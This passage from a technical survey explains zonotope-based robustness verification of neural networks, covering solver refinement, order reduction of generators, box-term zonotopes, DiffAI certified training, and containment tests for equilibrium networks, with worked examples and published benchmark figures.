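Another option is to compute better bounds for individual neurons with an optimization solver. For a ReLU with input a in [l, u] and output b, a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) uses a variable z that must be 0 or 1:

b ≥ 0, b ≥ a, b ≤ uz, b ≤ a − l(1 − z).

If z is 1, these conditions force b = a, and if z is 0, they force b = 0. The encoding is exact, but the solver may have to try many combinations of z values. Allowing z to take any value between 0 and 1 gives an ordinary linear program (LP), which is much faster to solve. Its solutions fill the triangle around each ReLU, which is why the LP bound on s is 3 and the MILP bound is 2.

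Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, combined both programs with DeepZ in a tool called RefineZono. It typically uses MILP for early layers, LP for later ones, and the tighter bounds to choose each ReLU's slope. Their example has two inputs in [0, 1] and computes

t = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
p = ReLU(t + 1), q = ReLU(t − 1)
A = 2p + q + 1.25, B = p − q + 1.

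The goal is to prove A > B. DeepZ bounds t − 1 by [−1.5, 1] and ends with A ≥ 1.65 and B ≤ 3.6. These bounds overlap, so they don't prove the property. Subtracting the affine forms also fails, because the lower bound on A − B is −0.45. MILP raises the lower bound of t − 1 to its true value, −1. LP then gives A ≥ 3.25 and B ≤ 3, which proves A > B.

The tighter neuron bound does not help by itself. It raises the slope from 0.4 to 0.5, but the affine form of t − 1 still ranges down to −1.5, so the lower bound on the difference of the affine forms falls from −0.45 to −0.75. The proof succeeds because of the LP in the last step.

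Another proof takes less computation. The difference A − B equals p + 2q + 0.25. DeepZ gives p ≥ 0.5, and q is never negative, so the difference is at least 0.75. A program can find this proof by merging the subtraction into the last layer and applying interval arithmetic to p and q. Remedies that take little computation are therefore worth trying before calling a solver.

Larger networks leave more for a solver to do. Singh and colleagues tested RefineZono on the first 100 test images of each dataset, leaving out those that the network misclassified. The table gives the share of images verified and the average time per image:

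| Network | δ | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.02 | 31%, 0.6 s | 47%, 0.2 s | 67%, 194 s |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 12%, 3.7 s | 30%, 0.9 s | 38%, 826 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 3,604 neurons | 0.12 | 7%, 1.4 s | 13%, 6 s | 21%, 748 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 neurons | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s | 80%, 193 s |
| CIFAR-10 6×100 | 0.0012 | 31%, 4 s | 46%, 0.6 s | 46%, 765 s |

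RefineZono verified at least as many images as the other two on every network, but it was often hundreds of times slower. On the CIFAR-10 network, it took more than 12 minutes per image to match the result DeepPoly got in under a second.

To save time, RefineZono gives the solver only some of the neurons, which it chooses by ranking them on the width of their bounds and the size of their outgoing weights. On the fully connected MNIST networks, it also limits each solver call to one second. This is sound because a MILP solver that stops early still returns a valid bound. Reversing the ranking on the 9×200 network reduced the number of verified images by only two, so the ranking matters less than the refinement itself.

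Zonotope bounds also speed up exact verification, because the MILP encoding uses the bounds l and u. On a 3×50 MNIST network, every exact method proved 85% of the images robust. The average time was 28 seconds with zonotope bounds, 123 with interval bounds and 35 with LP bounds, which are tighter but slower to compute.

### Zonotopes inside a Lagrangian decomposition

Jordan and colleagues use zonotopes to break one large optimization problem into smaller ones. A Lagrangian decomposition gives each layer its own copy of the values it shares with the next layer. The copies may differ, but their differences are weighted by Lagrange multipliers and added to the objective. The problem then separates into one small problem per layer, and any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the network's output. They use gradient ascent to search for the multipliers that give the highest bound.

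Each small problem needs a set that contains the layer's possible values. Earlier methods used boxes, which let every neuron vary independently. A zonotope gives a tighter bound, but finding the exact minimum over it is NP-hard, so Jordan and colleagues group the neurons in pairs. Each pair's zonotope is a polygon with at most two corners per generator. The minimum of a linear function of the ReLU inputs and outputs must lie at a corner, at a point where the polygon's edge crosses an axis, or at the origin, so a program can find it by checking these points.

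In the two-neuron example, the ReLU inputs fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The value of s is 2 at the first two corners and 0 at the other two and at the origin, so the range is exactly [0, 2]. A box would include the point (2, 2), where s is 4. The method is less exact for networks with many neurons per layer, because it ignores correlations between different pairs.

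Whether this is faster than LP depends on how many neurons need bounds. On an MNIST network with 5,196 neurons, bounding only the output took 10.9 seconds with paired zonotopes and 4.8 seconds with LP. Bounding every neuron took 2,132 seconds with LP and 52 seconds with a box-based decomposition followed by the zonotope method. That combination's bounds were comparable to or better than those of a method that took 289 seconds.

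Tighter bounds did not make up for the lack of splitting. On a 5×100 MNIST network with δ = 0.026, the zonotope method verified 28.5% of the images, compared with 19.8% for the box-based decomposition and 69.9% for β-CROWN, which splits neurons. On a small convolutional network, the figures were 52.6%, 16.6% and 72.7% respectively. The β-CROWN figures come from an earlier paper, so the running times are not directly comparable. Jordan and colleagues point out that their bounds could be used in a splitting procedure, but they doubt this would beat β-CROWN, which may solve millions of subproblems and computes each bound very quickly.

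The leading verifiers now combine several of these remedies. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP 2026 using linear bounds, slopes optimized by gradient ascent, and neuron splitting, plus mixed-integer programs for smaller networks. PyRAT came third and CORA sixth among 13 tools.

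## Growth in the number of generators and how to reduce it

Slope optimization and splitting run the zonotope analysis many times, so the time per pass matters. That time depends mainly on the number of generators, which can grow at every nonlinear layer.

### Counting the generators

The analysis starts with one generator per uncertain input if each input varies independently. Linear layers add none, and the DeepZ rule adds one for every unstable ReLU. At any point in the network, the count is therefore

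uncertain inputs + unstable ReLUs so far.

Sigmoid and tanh add one generator for every neuron whose input varies. For an L∞ ball around an MNIST image, a tanh network with nine layers of 200 neurons starts with 784 generators and ends with 784 + 1,800 = 2,584. A ReLU network of the same size ends with 1,384 if a third of its neurons are unstable. A 2 × 2 max pooling patch can add three generators, because computing its maximum takes three pairwise maxima. Exact encodings of ReLU add several symbols per neuron, together with constraints.

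### Time and memory

Take a dense layer with m inputs and n outputs. Running it on a single input takes nm multiplications. A zonotope with p generators has p + 1 vectors to pass through the layer, including the center, so the analysis takes

nm(p + 1) multiplications and stores n(p + 1) numbers.

Computing the bounds and applying the ReLU rule take only about np operations each, so the dense layers dominate the running time.

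For 10,000 neurons and 20,000 generators, the generator matrix has 200 million entries and takes up 1.6 GB at 8 bytes per entry. Passing it through another dense layer of 10,000 neurons takes 2 × 10¹² multiplications, 20,000 times as many as for one image. Singh and colleagues store every entry as an interval to account for rounding, which doubles the memory to 3.2 GB. They ran DeepZ's convolutional and residual tests on a machine with 512 GB of memory.

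Depth increases the time faster than linearly. If L layers each have n neurons and u of them are unstable, the generator count rises by u per layer, and the total time is about

n²(Lp₀ + uL²/2),

where p₀ is the number of input generators. In a deep network, the second term dominates, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the time.

A larger input region starts with the same number of generators but makes more neurons unstable, which is why the DeepZ timings rose with δ. A first-layer neuron's half-width is δ times the sum of its absolute weights, and the neuron is unstable if this half-width exceeds its absolute value at the center. For example, a neuron with value 0.5 at the center and absolute weights that add up to 4 becomes unstable when δ passes 0.125. Splitting the input region usually leaves fewer unstable neurons in each piece, so one piece takes less time to analyze than the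 whole region.

### Replacing small generators with a box

Order reduction replaces a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. The order is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions, which here is the number of neurons in the layer. The most common method is due to Girard, and Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, describe it as follows:

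1. Give each generator g the score ‖g‖₁ − ‖g‖∞, which is the sum of its absolute entries minus the largest one.
2. Keep the generators with the highest scores.
3. For each neuron i, add up the absolute weights of all other generators. Call the total dᵢ.
4. Replace those generators with a box: one new generator per neuron, with dᵢ in row i and zeros elsewhere.

A generator that affects only one neuron has a score of 0, and boxing it loses no precision. A high score means that the generator links several neurons strongly. Some methods rank generators differently, such as Combastel's, which ranks them by length. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) calls that rule Girard's, so it is worth checking a library's documentation to see which rule it uses.

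To prove that the reduction is sound, write any point of the original zonotope as c + Kε + Sσ, where K contains the kept generators and S the others. Entry i of Sσ lies between −dᵢ and dᵢ, because every entry of σ is between −1 and 1. Set ηᵢ to this entry divided by dᵢ, or to 0 if dᵢ is 0. Then ηᵢ lies in [−1, 1], and the point equals

c + Kε + Dη,

where D is the diagonal matrix of the dᵢ. Every original point is therefore in the reduced zonotope.

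The kept symbols have the same values as before, so they still link the layer to the inputs and to other branches of the network. The new symbols need unused identifiers. In a residual block, reducing both branches as one zonotope avoids boxing a symbol in one branch while the other still uses it.

### A worked example

Suppose two neurons x₁ and x₂ have the generators

(1, 1), (1, −1), (0.2, 0.1), (0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, −0.1).

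The first two have a score of 1 and the others a score of 0.1. Keeping the first two leaves three to box, with d₁ = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4 and d₂ = 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. The reduced zonotope has four generators:

(1, 1), (1, −1), (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.5).

The bounds on each neuron stay the same, with half-widths of 2.4 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂. Boxing always preserves these bounds, because dᵢ equals the amount the removed generators contributed to the half-width of neuron i.

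The loss appears when a later layer combines the neurons. The half-width of x₁ − x₂ was

0 + 2 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.5,

and after the reduction it is 0 + 2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.9. If x₁ − x₂ is 2.7 at the center, the original zonotope proves that x₁ is larger than x₂, but the reduced one does not.

### Rotating the box or scaling the generators

The box can follow directions other than the coordinate axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) can align it with the perpendicular directions along which the removed generators vary most and least. Clustering groups generators that point in similar directions and uses one representative per group as a side of the enclosing shape. Optimization searches directly for the enclosing shape with the smallest volume.

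Scaling methods lengthen the generators they keep instead of adding a box. Scott's method keeps as many linearly independent generators as there are dimensions and writes each removed generator as a linear combination of them. It then multiplies each kept generator by 1 plus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. In the example, the removed generator (0.2, 0.1) equals 0.15(1, 1) + 0.05(1, −1). With the other two removed generators included, the absolute coefficients sum to 0.35 for (1, 1) and 0.25 for (1, −1), so the result has two generators, 1.35(1, 1) and 1.25(1, −1).

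The methods compare as follows on this example, with half-widths in the middle columns:

| Method | Generators | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 13.3 |
| Keep two, box the rest | 4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 16.0 |
| Keep two, PCA box | 4 | 2.54 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 14.7 |
| Scaling | 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Box everything | 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 24.0 |

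Scaling does well here because the two large generators are perpendicular and all the others are small. But PCA and scaling both widen the bounds on individual neurons, and the ReLU rule depends on those bounds. If x₁ is 2.5 at the center, scaling lowers its lower bound from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes the neuron unstable. A program can avoid this by computing the bounds before reducing the zonotope, since those bounds still contain every value the neuron can actually take.

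### Published comparisons

Kopetzki and colleagues tested the methods on random zonotopes, 100 for each combination of dimension and order, and reduced each zonotope to order 1. They measured looseness by the volume ratio raised to the power 1/n, where n is the dimension, which is roughly the average stretch per dimension. The first two rows below compare the result with the original zonotope. The last two compare it with the plain box, because the original volume was too hard to compute.

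| Dimensions | Order | Box | PCA | Clustering | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.62 | 2.04 | 1.35 |
| 15 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 | 2.24 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 0.92 | – | – |

Optimization gave the tightest result in 6 and 15 dimensions, but it took about 4 seconds per zonotope in 6 dimensions and 35 seconds in 15. Clustering was unreliable and occasionally returned enormous shapes. From 20 dimensions up, only the box and PCA were fast enough to be feasible, taking a few milliseconds or less. PCA's ratio of 0.92 in 60 dimensions means that its volume was less than 1% of the box's, but its stretch per dimension was only 8% smaller. The 8% figure is a better guide to the benefit because a robustness proof depends on widths in a few directions.

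No method was best everywhere in other tests either. *A practical algorithm for volume estimation based on billiard trajectories* (2019) found that the looseness of PCA grows with the dimension (tested up to 30) but not with the order. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) measured the same average volume error, 0.673%, for Girard's method and PCA on sets from a pendulum model, and concluded that the geometry of the sets mattered more than the method.

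Theory suggests that much smaller representations are possible. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a randomized way to approximate a zonotope with few generators. But the approximation can leave out some of the zonotope's points, so a verifier would have to enlarge it and confirm that it contains the original.

### When reduction saves anything

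These comparisons come mostly from the study of physical systems, whose sets have few dimensions and many generators. A network layer can have thousands of neurons and an order close to 1, and then boxing saves little because the box needs one generator per neuron. With 10,000 neurons and 20,000 generators, keeping 5,000 generators and boxing the rest leaves 15,000, since the box adds 10,000. Boxing can also increase the count if a layer has fewer generators than neurons. For example, if a layer of 10,000 neurons has 784 generators, replacing half of them can add as many as 10,000 new ones.

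Narrow layers are the best place to reduce the number of generators. In a layer with 200 neurons and 2,000 generators, keeping the top 200 generators and replacing the rest with a box, which needs one generator per neuron, leaves 400. The next dense layer then takes about a fifth of the time to process.

For a fixed choice of kept generators, boxing just before a ReLU layer gives the same set as boxing just after it, because boxing leaves each neuron's bounds unchanged and the DeepZ rule multiplies all of a neuron's weights by the same slope. But reducing after the ReLU needs fewer generators. The new error symbols each affect only one neuron, so they already form a box, and the program can add the removed weights to theirs. Storing this box as a separate list gives the zonotope with a box term.

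The rotated and scaled enclosures are harder to use in wide layers. Scott's method needs at least as many independent generators as neurons. Neurons that are always inactive have rows of zeros, so the program must remove them before applying the method. For the layer with 10,000 neurons and 20,000 generators, solving for the coefficients takes roughly as much arithmetic as passing the zonotope through another dense layer.

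### Reduction methods for networks

Mirman and colleagues designed a reduction for neural networks in 2019 as part of their decorrelation layers. It keeps the k generators with the largest sums of absolute weights and replaces the rest with a box. This ranking is simpler than Girard's, but it can keep generators that affect only one neuron at the expense of more useful ones. For example, it ranks (1, 0) above (0.3, 0.3), although boxing (1, 0) loses no precision. PyRAT, by Lemesle and colleagues, merges noise symbols when their number exceeds a set limit. Users can tune the merging for each network, and the choice of symbols can use a criterion by Kashiwagi.

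A better choice can take the next layer into account. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, measure the loss from boxing a generator g before a linear map W as

‖|W||g|‖₁ − ‖Wg‖₁,

where |W| and |g| contain absolute values. The first term is the total width after boxing, and the second is the width without it. If the next layer in the example computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each of the three small generators has a loss of 0.2. The total of 0.6 matches the increase in the two half-widths, from 2.7 to 2.9 and from 2.5 to 2.9. Scaling has a similar formula, which gives a loss of 0 here. RAZeR compares the two losses for each generator and chooses the smaller one.

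Krsmanović and colleagues tested RAZeR on eleven nonlinear dynamical systems. It gave tighter final sets than the best of four standard methods in almost all cases and took about 10% longer on average. They attribute its worse results on two kinds of system to inaccurate predictions of the next map. They name neural network verification as an application but did not test it. Neural networks should suit the method in one respect, because the next layer's weights are known exactly. Near the output, W can instead contain the score differences that the property requires, so that the reduction adds as little as possible in those directions.

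*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2026 work on transformers, keeps the K generators with the largest absolute sums and combines the rest into one remainder per token, the unit of text that a language model processes. It reports certifying between 90% and 96.7% of cases on BERT-tiny, a small language model, for K from 32 to 1,024. The printed formula gives each remainder a single symbol, which is not sound in general. In the two-neuron example, it would replace the three small generators with (0.4, 0.5), which can change x₁ − x₂ by at most 0.1, while the original generators can change it by 0.5. The reported rates are convincing only if the implementation encloses the remainder in some other way, such as with one symbol per coordinate.

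### How errors build up and how many generators to keep

Each reduction is a milder form of the re-boxing described in the section on linear layers, so the losses build up with depth. Wider bounds can also make more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a generator, so part of the saving from an aggressive reduction can be lost.

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) measured this build-up in networks that predict the next state of a physical system. Girard's method reduces the output zonotope of each step before it becomes the input of the next. For two systems with eight-layer networks, raising the order from 20 to 200 made the set after 20 steps about ten times smaller, but going from 100 to 200 changed little. The remaining looseness must come mainly from other approximations, such as those at the nonlinear layers.

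A user can apply the same test to a single network by doubling the limit on generators until the final bounds stop improving. If the program labels the box symbols by the layer that created them, the user can also estimate the direct effect of the reductions from the final affine form of a score difference. The reductions can have directly loosened the bound on that difference by at most the sum of the box symbols' absolute coefficients. This sum leaves out the indirect effect of wider bounds on later ReLUs.

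A reduction should give priority to keeping input symbols. Once it boxes them, the output no longer shows which inputs could violate the property, and both the search for counterexamples and the choice of splits use that information. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) likewise recommends preserving the more significant symbols, because shared dependencies limit later over-approximation.

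Reducing a zonotope all the way to a box loses precision but is sometimes useful. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) reuses proofs between similar input sets. If the zonotope of a new set lies inside a region that the verifier has already proved safe from the same layer onward, the verifier can skip the rest of the proof. Checking containment is slow for a general zonotope but takes only two comparisons per neuron for a box. Enlarging a provable region to a box can make it unprovable, so Fischer and colleagues shrink the box until the verifier can prove it safe. For attacks that change a 2 × 2 patch of an MNIST image, 729 patch positions need a proof, and many can share one box.

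### Sparse matrices and graphics processors

Storing only the nonzero entries of new generators can reduce memory and computation without enlarging the zonotope. Right after a ReLU layer, each new generator has a single nonzero entry. For 10,000 unstable neurons, a full matrix of these generators takes 800 MB, while a list of the nonzero entries takes 80 kB. The next dense layer is also fast to apply to them, because it maps each generator to one column of the weight matrix times a constant. After that layer, most of their entries are nonzero, so sparse storage no longer helps.

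Generators stay sparse for longer in convolutional networks. If each layer has 32 channels of 28 × 28 neurons and 3 × 3 filters, an error in one neuron reaches at most 288 of the 25,088 neurons (1.1%) in the next layer and 3.2% of those in the layer after. Sparse storage, which records only the nonzero entries and their positions, therefore helps most in the early layers.

Graphics processors do the same arithmetic as ordinary processors but perform many multiplications at once, which suits large generator matrices. PyRAT uses the NumPy library for small networks, where NumPy is faster, and can use PyTorch on a graphics processor for large ones. In that mode it can't control the direction of rounding, so its results no longer account for rounding errors. Storing numbers in 4 bytes instead of 8 halves the memory they take up but makes those errors larger.

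If the generator matrix does not fit in memory, a program can pass the generators through a linear layer in blocks. For 10,000 neurons, a block of 1,000 generators takes 80 MB. The ReLU rule requires bounds computed from all the blocks, so the program must either store each block elsewhere or compute it again. Verifiers that split the input set can also save memory by storing only the input bounds of each piece still waiting for analysis. For an MNIST image, that is 1,568 numbers per piece.

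## Zonotopes with an added box: cheaper analysis, training and repeated layers

Order reduction removes generators after they have accumulated. A zonotope with a box term avoids creating many of them by storing ReLU errors in a single number per neuron. The generator matrix keeps the same number of columns from layer to layer, but the errors in the box can no longer cancel. The fixed number of columns is useful in training, where the analysis runs on every image in every pass over the data. A variant handles networks that apply the same layer repeatedly.

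### The box term and its linear rule

The set consists of the points

c + diag(b)β + Gε, with every entry of β and ε between −1 and 1.

The center c and the generator matrix G are as before. The vector b holds one nonnegative number per neuron, and diag(b) is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, so the symbol βᵢ affects only neuron i. If b is zero, the set is an ordinary zonotope, and if G has no columns, it is a box. The interval bounds of neuron i are cᵢ ± (bᵢ + Σⱼ|Gᵢⱼ|).

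Goubault and Putot added a box term to zonotopes in 2008 to compute loop invariants, statements that hold on every pass through a program's loop. Mirman and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2018 in their training method, DiffAI.

A linear layer with weight matrix W maps the set exactly to

Wc + W diag(b)β + WGε, plus the bias.

The middle term is usually no longer a box, because βⱼ now affects every neuron that receives input from neuron j. To restore the form, the analysis encloses this term in a box. Its i-th entry is Σⱼ Wᵢⱼbⱼβⱼ, which can reach at most Σⱼ|Wᵢⱼ|bⱼ in absolute value. The rule is therefore

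G becomes WG, and b becomes |W|b,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. With p generators, the layer processes p + 2 vectors: the center, the generators and b. But |W| has no negative entries, so box errors only ever add up.

The two-neuron network, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs in [−1, 1], shows the effect. As before, s is the sum of h₁ and h₂ and t is their difference, and a further layer computes s + t. In the plain zonotope, the ReLU errors are 0.5ε₃ in h₁ and 0.5ε₄ in h₂. In s + t, ε₄ cancels, which leaves

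1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃, with bounds [−2, 4].

With box terms, the two ReLU errors are 0.5β₁ and 0.5β₂. The next layer adds their sizes for both outputs and gives each output a fresh symbol:

s = 1 + ε₁ + β₁
t = ε₂ + β₂
s + t = 1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + 2β, with bounds [−3, 5].

The true range is [0, 4], since s + t equals 2h₁. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 6], which is as wide as the result with box terms. The generators for x₁ and x₂ therefore don't narrow the range here, but intersecting the two results gives the tighter range [−2, 5].

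The same weakness affects residual blocks. If h is β₁ and a branch computes −0.5h, their exact sum is 0.5β₁. Box terms don't record the sign of the branch's error, so the magnitudes 1 and 0.5 add to give an error of 1.5.

### DiffAI's rules for ReLU

DiffAI has several rules for an unstable neuron with input x in [l, u]. The simplest two use the slopes 0 and 1, which the DeepZ section compared with DeepZ's own slope:

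- zBox, with slope 0, returns u/2 + (u/2)ε_new.
- zDiag, with slope 1, returns x − l/2 + (−l/2)ε_new.

The area of the parallelogram is u(u − l) for zBox and −l(u − l) for zDiag. For x in [−1, 3], these areas are 12 and 4, compared with 3 for DeepZ.

For each neuron, zSwitch picks whichever of zBox and zDiag has the smaller area, which is zBox if −l is greater than u and zDiag if u is greater than −l. When −l and u are nearly equal, a tiny change in the network's weights can reverse the choice. For x in [−1, 1], switching from zBox to zDiag would move the output bounds from [0, 1] to [−1, 2]. Such jumps are a problem in training because a gradient describes only gradual changes.

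An average of the two rules, as in zSmooth, removes the jump. It is sound because both results cover the true output for the same x. For example, weights of −l/(u − l) for zBox and u/(u − l) for zDiag turn x in [−1, 3] into

0.75x + 0.75 + 0.75ε_new.

This has the same slope as DeepZ's result, but the new error is twice as large.

The rules hSwitch and hSmooth apply the same choices to a zonotope with a box term. They multiply the neuron's generator weights and its entry in b by the slope, then add the new error to that entry instead of creating a generator, so G keeps the same number of columns however many neurons are unstable.

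### Training on whole sets

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss computed at each training image, while DiffAI computes the loss from the output set for a ball around the image. It calculates the bounds on that set using multiplications, additions, absolute values and the ReLU rules. These have derivatives almost everywhere, so gradient descent can reduce this loss too.

The original DiffAI used a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the right label leads by a large enough margin. A later version computes the usual cross-entropy loss at the worst combination of scores that the bounds allow, with the right label at its lower bound and all others at their upper bounds. Suppose the right label's score lies in [2, 4] and the only other score lies in [1, 3]. At the center, the scores are 3 and 2, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31. At the worst combination, they are 2 and 3,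 and the loss is log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. Training can reduce this worst-case loss by increasing the right label's lead or by narrowing the bounds.

Networks trained this way are much easier to verify, and even interval analysis can be enough. Fischer and colleagues analyzed a DiffAI-trained MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons and 94% accuracy. Interval analysis proved that the network classified 89.7% of the test images correctly throughout an L∞ ball of radius 0.1, and 81.4% of them throughout a ball of radius 0.2.

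A more precise analysis is therefore not necessarily better for training. Interval bound propagation, a later 2018 method, trains with intervals alone and, according to Mirman and colleagues, improves on DiffAI's results. It does so by changing the loss and gradually raising both the radius and the weight of the worst-case loss. One version of this schedule uses only the ordinary loss for 150 epochs (passes over the training data), then raises the radius to its full value and the weight of the worst-case loss to one half over the next ten epochs.

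### Moving errors between the box and the generators

In 2019 Mirman and colleagues extended DiffAI with "abstract layers", which change how the analysis represents a set but not what the network computes. A correlation layer moves the box error of each selected neuron into a separate generator. The set stays the same, but the analysis can then track these errors exactly through the next linear layer. In the two-neuron example, a correlation layer after the ReLUs turns 0.5β₁ and 0.5β₂ back into 0.5ε₃ and 0.5ε₄, and the bounds on s + t return to [−2, 4]. A decorrelation layer, described in the section on linear layers, does the reverse.

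The network's designer decides where to put these layers. One arrangement for a CIFAR-10 network starts with a box and gives generators to the 32 input values with the highest upper bounds. It reduces the number to 8 after the first layer, to 4 after the first residual block and to none after the second. Before the last few layers, it creates 10 new generators.

Early in the training of very deep networks, the bounds can grow so fast from layer to layer that they exceed the largest number the computer can store, which makes the final loss useless. Mirman and colleagues therefore add a loss at an intermediate layer that penalizes wide, overlapping neuron intervals.

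They trained on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ radius of 8/255 ≈ 0.031 and tested on all 10,000 test images. The table gives the best verified rate for four networks:

| Network | Neurons | Time per epoch | Accuracy | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | 303 s | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| SkipNet-18 | 558,000 | 260 s | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 233 s | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-Large | 639,000 | 527 s | 38.1% | 3.0% |

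Two deeper networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, also had verified rates of about a fifth. DenseNet-100 was so large that the final check used only intervals. Earlier systems for provable training had handled at most about 230,000 neurons, far fewer than these networks have. But the classifiers' accuracy would be too low for practical use, since guessing among ten categories already gives 10%.

Abstract layers gave mixed results. With one training scheme for ResNet-Tiny, the arrangement described above raised the verified rate from 17.7% to 19.6%, but each epoch took 220 seconds instead of 130. Attacks failed on 21.9% of the images, so a tighter analysis could have added at most 2.3 percentage points, and most of the shortfall came from the network itself. On SkipNet-18, abstract layers combined with the intermediate loss lowered the verified rate from 20.5% to 18.5% and more than tripled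 the training time. ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 did best without additional abstract layers. Mirman and colleagues suggest that a network with many shortcuts may first learn a small provable network and then use the other layers where they do little harm.

### When a loss of zero is a proof

A low training loss for a classifier proves nothing about new images, because the loss covers only balls around the training images. But when a property concerns one fixed region, the training loss can prove it. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses zonotopes to train a network whose loss reaches zero only if the property holds.

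Their networks are barrier certificates. Such a certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state of a moving system, such as a robot, and proves that the system never enters an unsafe state. It has to meet three conditions:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is at most 0 at every state in which the system can start.
- Wherever B is 0, the system's motion makes B decrease.

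Along any path from a starting state to an unsafe state, B would have to reach 0 and increase from there, which the third condition rules out.

Each condition contributes one part of the loss. For the first, the analysis sends the unsafe states through the network as a zonotope, computes a lower bound L on B and adds max(0, m − L) to the loss, where m is a small positive number. This part is zero only if L is at least m, which means B is positive at every unsafe state. The other two parts penalize upper bounds in the same way. Training can stop once the loss is zero, whereas earlier methods trained B on sampled states, ran a separate verifier and started again if it found a counterexample.

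The third condition is the hardest to check because the states with B = 0 change whenever the weights do. Kranzlmüller and colleagues split the state space into pieces and use the noise symbols to discard the parts where B cannot be 0. For example, suppose B = 0.5 + ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ on some piece, where ε₁ comes from the state and ε₂ from an approximation error. B can be 0 only if ε₁ is between −0.6 and −0.4, so the analysis can ignore the rest of the piece. It then encloses the gradient of B and the direction of motion on the remaining part and bounds their product. Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that the method scales well with the number of state variables.

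### Networks that repeat one layer

All the networks so far have a fixed number of layers. An equilibrium network instead applies the same layer again and again until its values stop changing. For an input x, it looks for a fixed point z* with

z* = ReLU(Wz* + Ux + v),

where W and U are weight matrices and v is a bias, and then applies a linear layer to z*. Monotone equilibrium networks restrict W so that every input has exactly one fixed point.

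A verifier must compute a set that contains the fixed points for all inputs in X. The usual analysis of a loop joins the sets from all its rounds, so the result also includes values the network computes before it converges. For example, a single neuron with z = ReLU(0.5z + x) and x in [1, 2] has the fixed point 2x, so the exact set is [2, 4]. If the computation starts at z = 0, the joined set must contain 0, and the analysis cannot prove that the final value is at least 1.8.

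*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) avoids the join. Its analysis applies a sound transformer to a set S for one round. If the result S′ lies inside S, then S′ contains all the fixed points, because a real computation that starts in S moves into S′ and stays there. The computation converges to the fixed point, which is also in S′ because S′ includes its boundary.

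In the example, intervals are enough to find such a set. Starting from S = [1, 5], one round gives

0.5 × [1, 5] + [1, 2] = [1.5, 4.5],

which lies inside [1, 5]. Further rounds can tighten the result, because a real round maps each fixed point to itself and a sound transformer therefore never loses one. The next two rounds give [1.75, 4.25] and [1.875, 4.125], and the second proves that the final value is at least 1.8.

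The starting set has to be large enough for the test to succeed. The fixed point for x = 1.5 is 3, and starting from [3, 3] gives [2.5, 3.5], then [2.25, 3.75] and so on. Each set contains the previous one, so the test never succeeds. Müller and colleagues therefore enlarge the set until one round shrinks it.

The argument requires every real computation to converge. Applying an equilibrium layer repeatedly can diverge, so these networks use a solver that, for example, moves only part of the way to the new value in each round. The analysis follows the solver's steps, but the proof covers the exact fixed point, not the approximate value where the solver stops.

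### A fast test for containment

Each round requires testing whether one zonotope lies inside another. Müller and colleagues cite a proof that the exact test is co-NP-complete, so all known methods can take exponential time. The running time of an approximate test based on linear programming grows roughly with the sixth power of the number of dimensions, which makes it impractical above about 50 dimensions. Repeated rounds also keep adding generators to a plain zonotope.

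Their solution is the CH-Zonotope, a zonotope with a box term whose generator matrix can be made square and invertible. With n neurons, it then has n generators and n box errors. Write the outer set with c, b and G and the inner one with c′, b′ and G′. Only G has to be invertible. The outer box can absorb the inner box and the shift between the centers, except for a remainder of at most

dᵢ = max(0, |c′ᵢ − cᵢ| + b′ᵢ − bᵢ)

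in coordinate i. The outer generators have to cover this remainder and the inner generators. Multiplying by G⁻¹ gives the noise-symbol values this requires, so the inner set is contained if, for every row,

the sum of the absolute entries of G⁻¹G′ and of G⁻¹diag(d) is at most 1.

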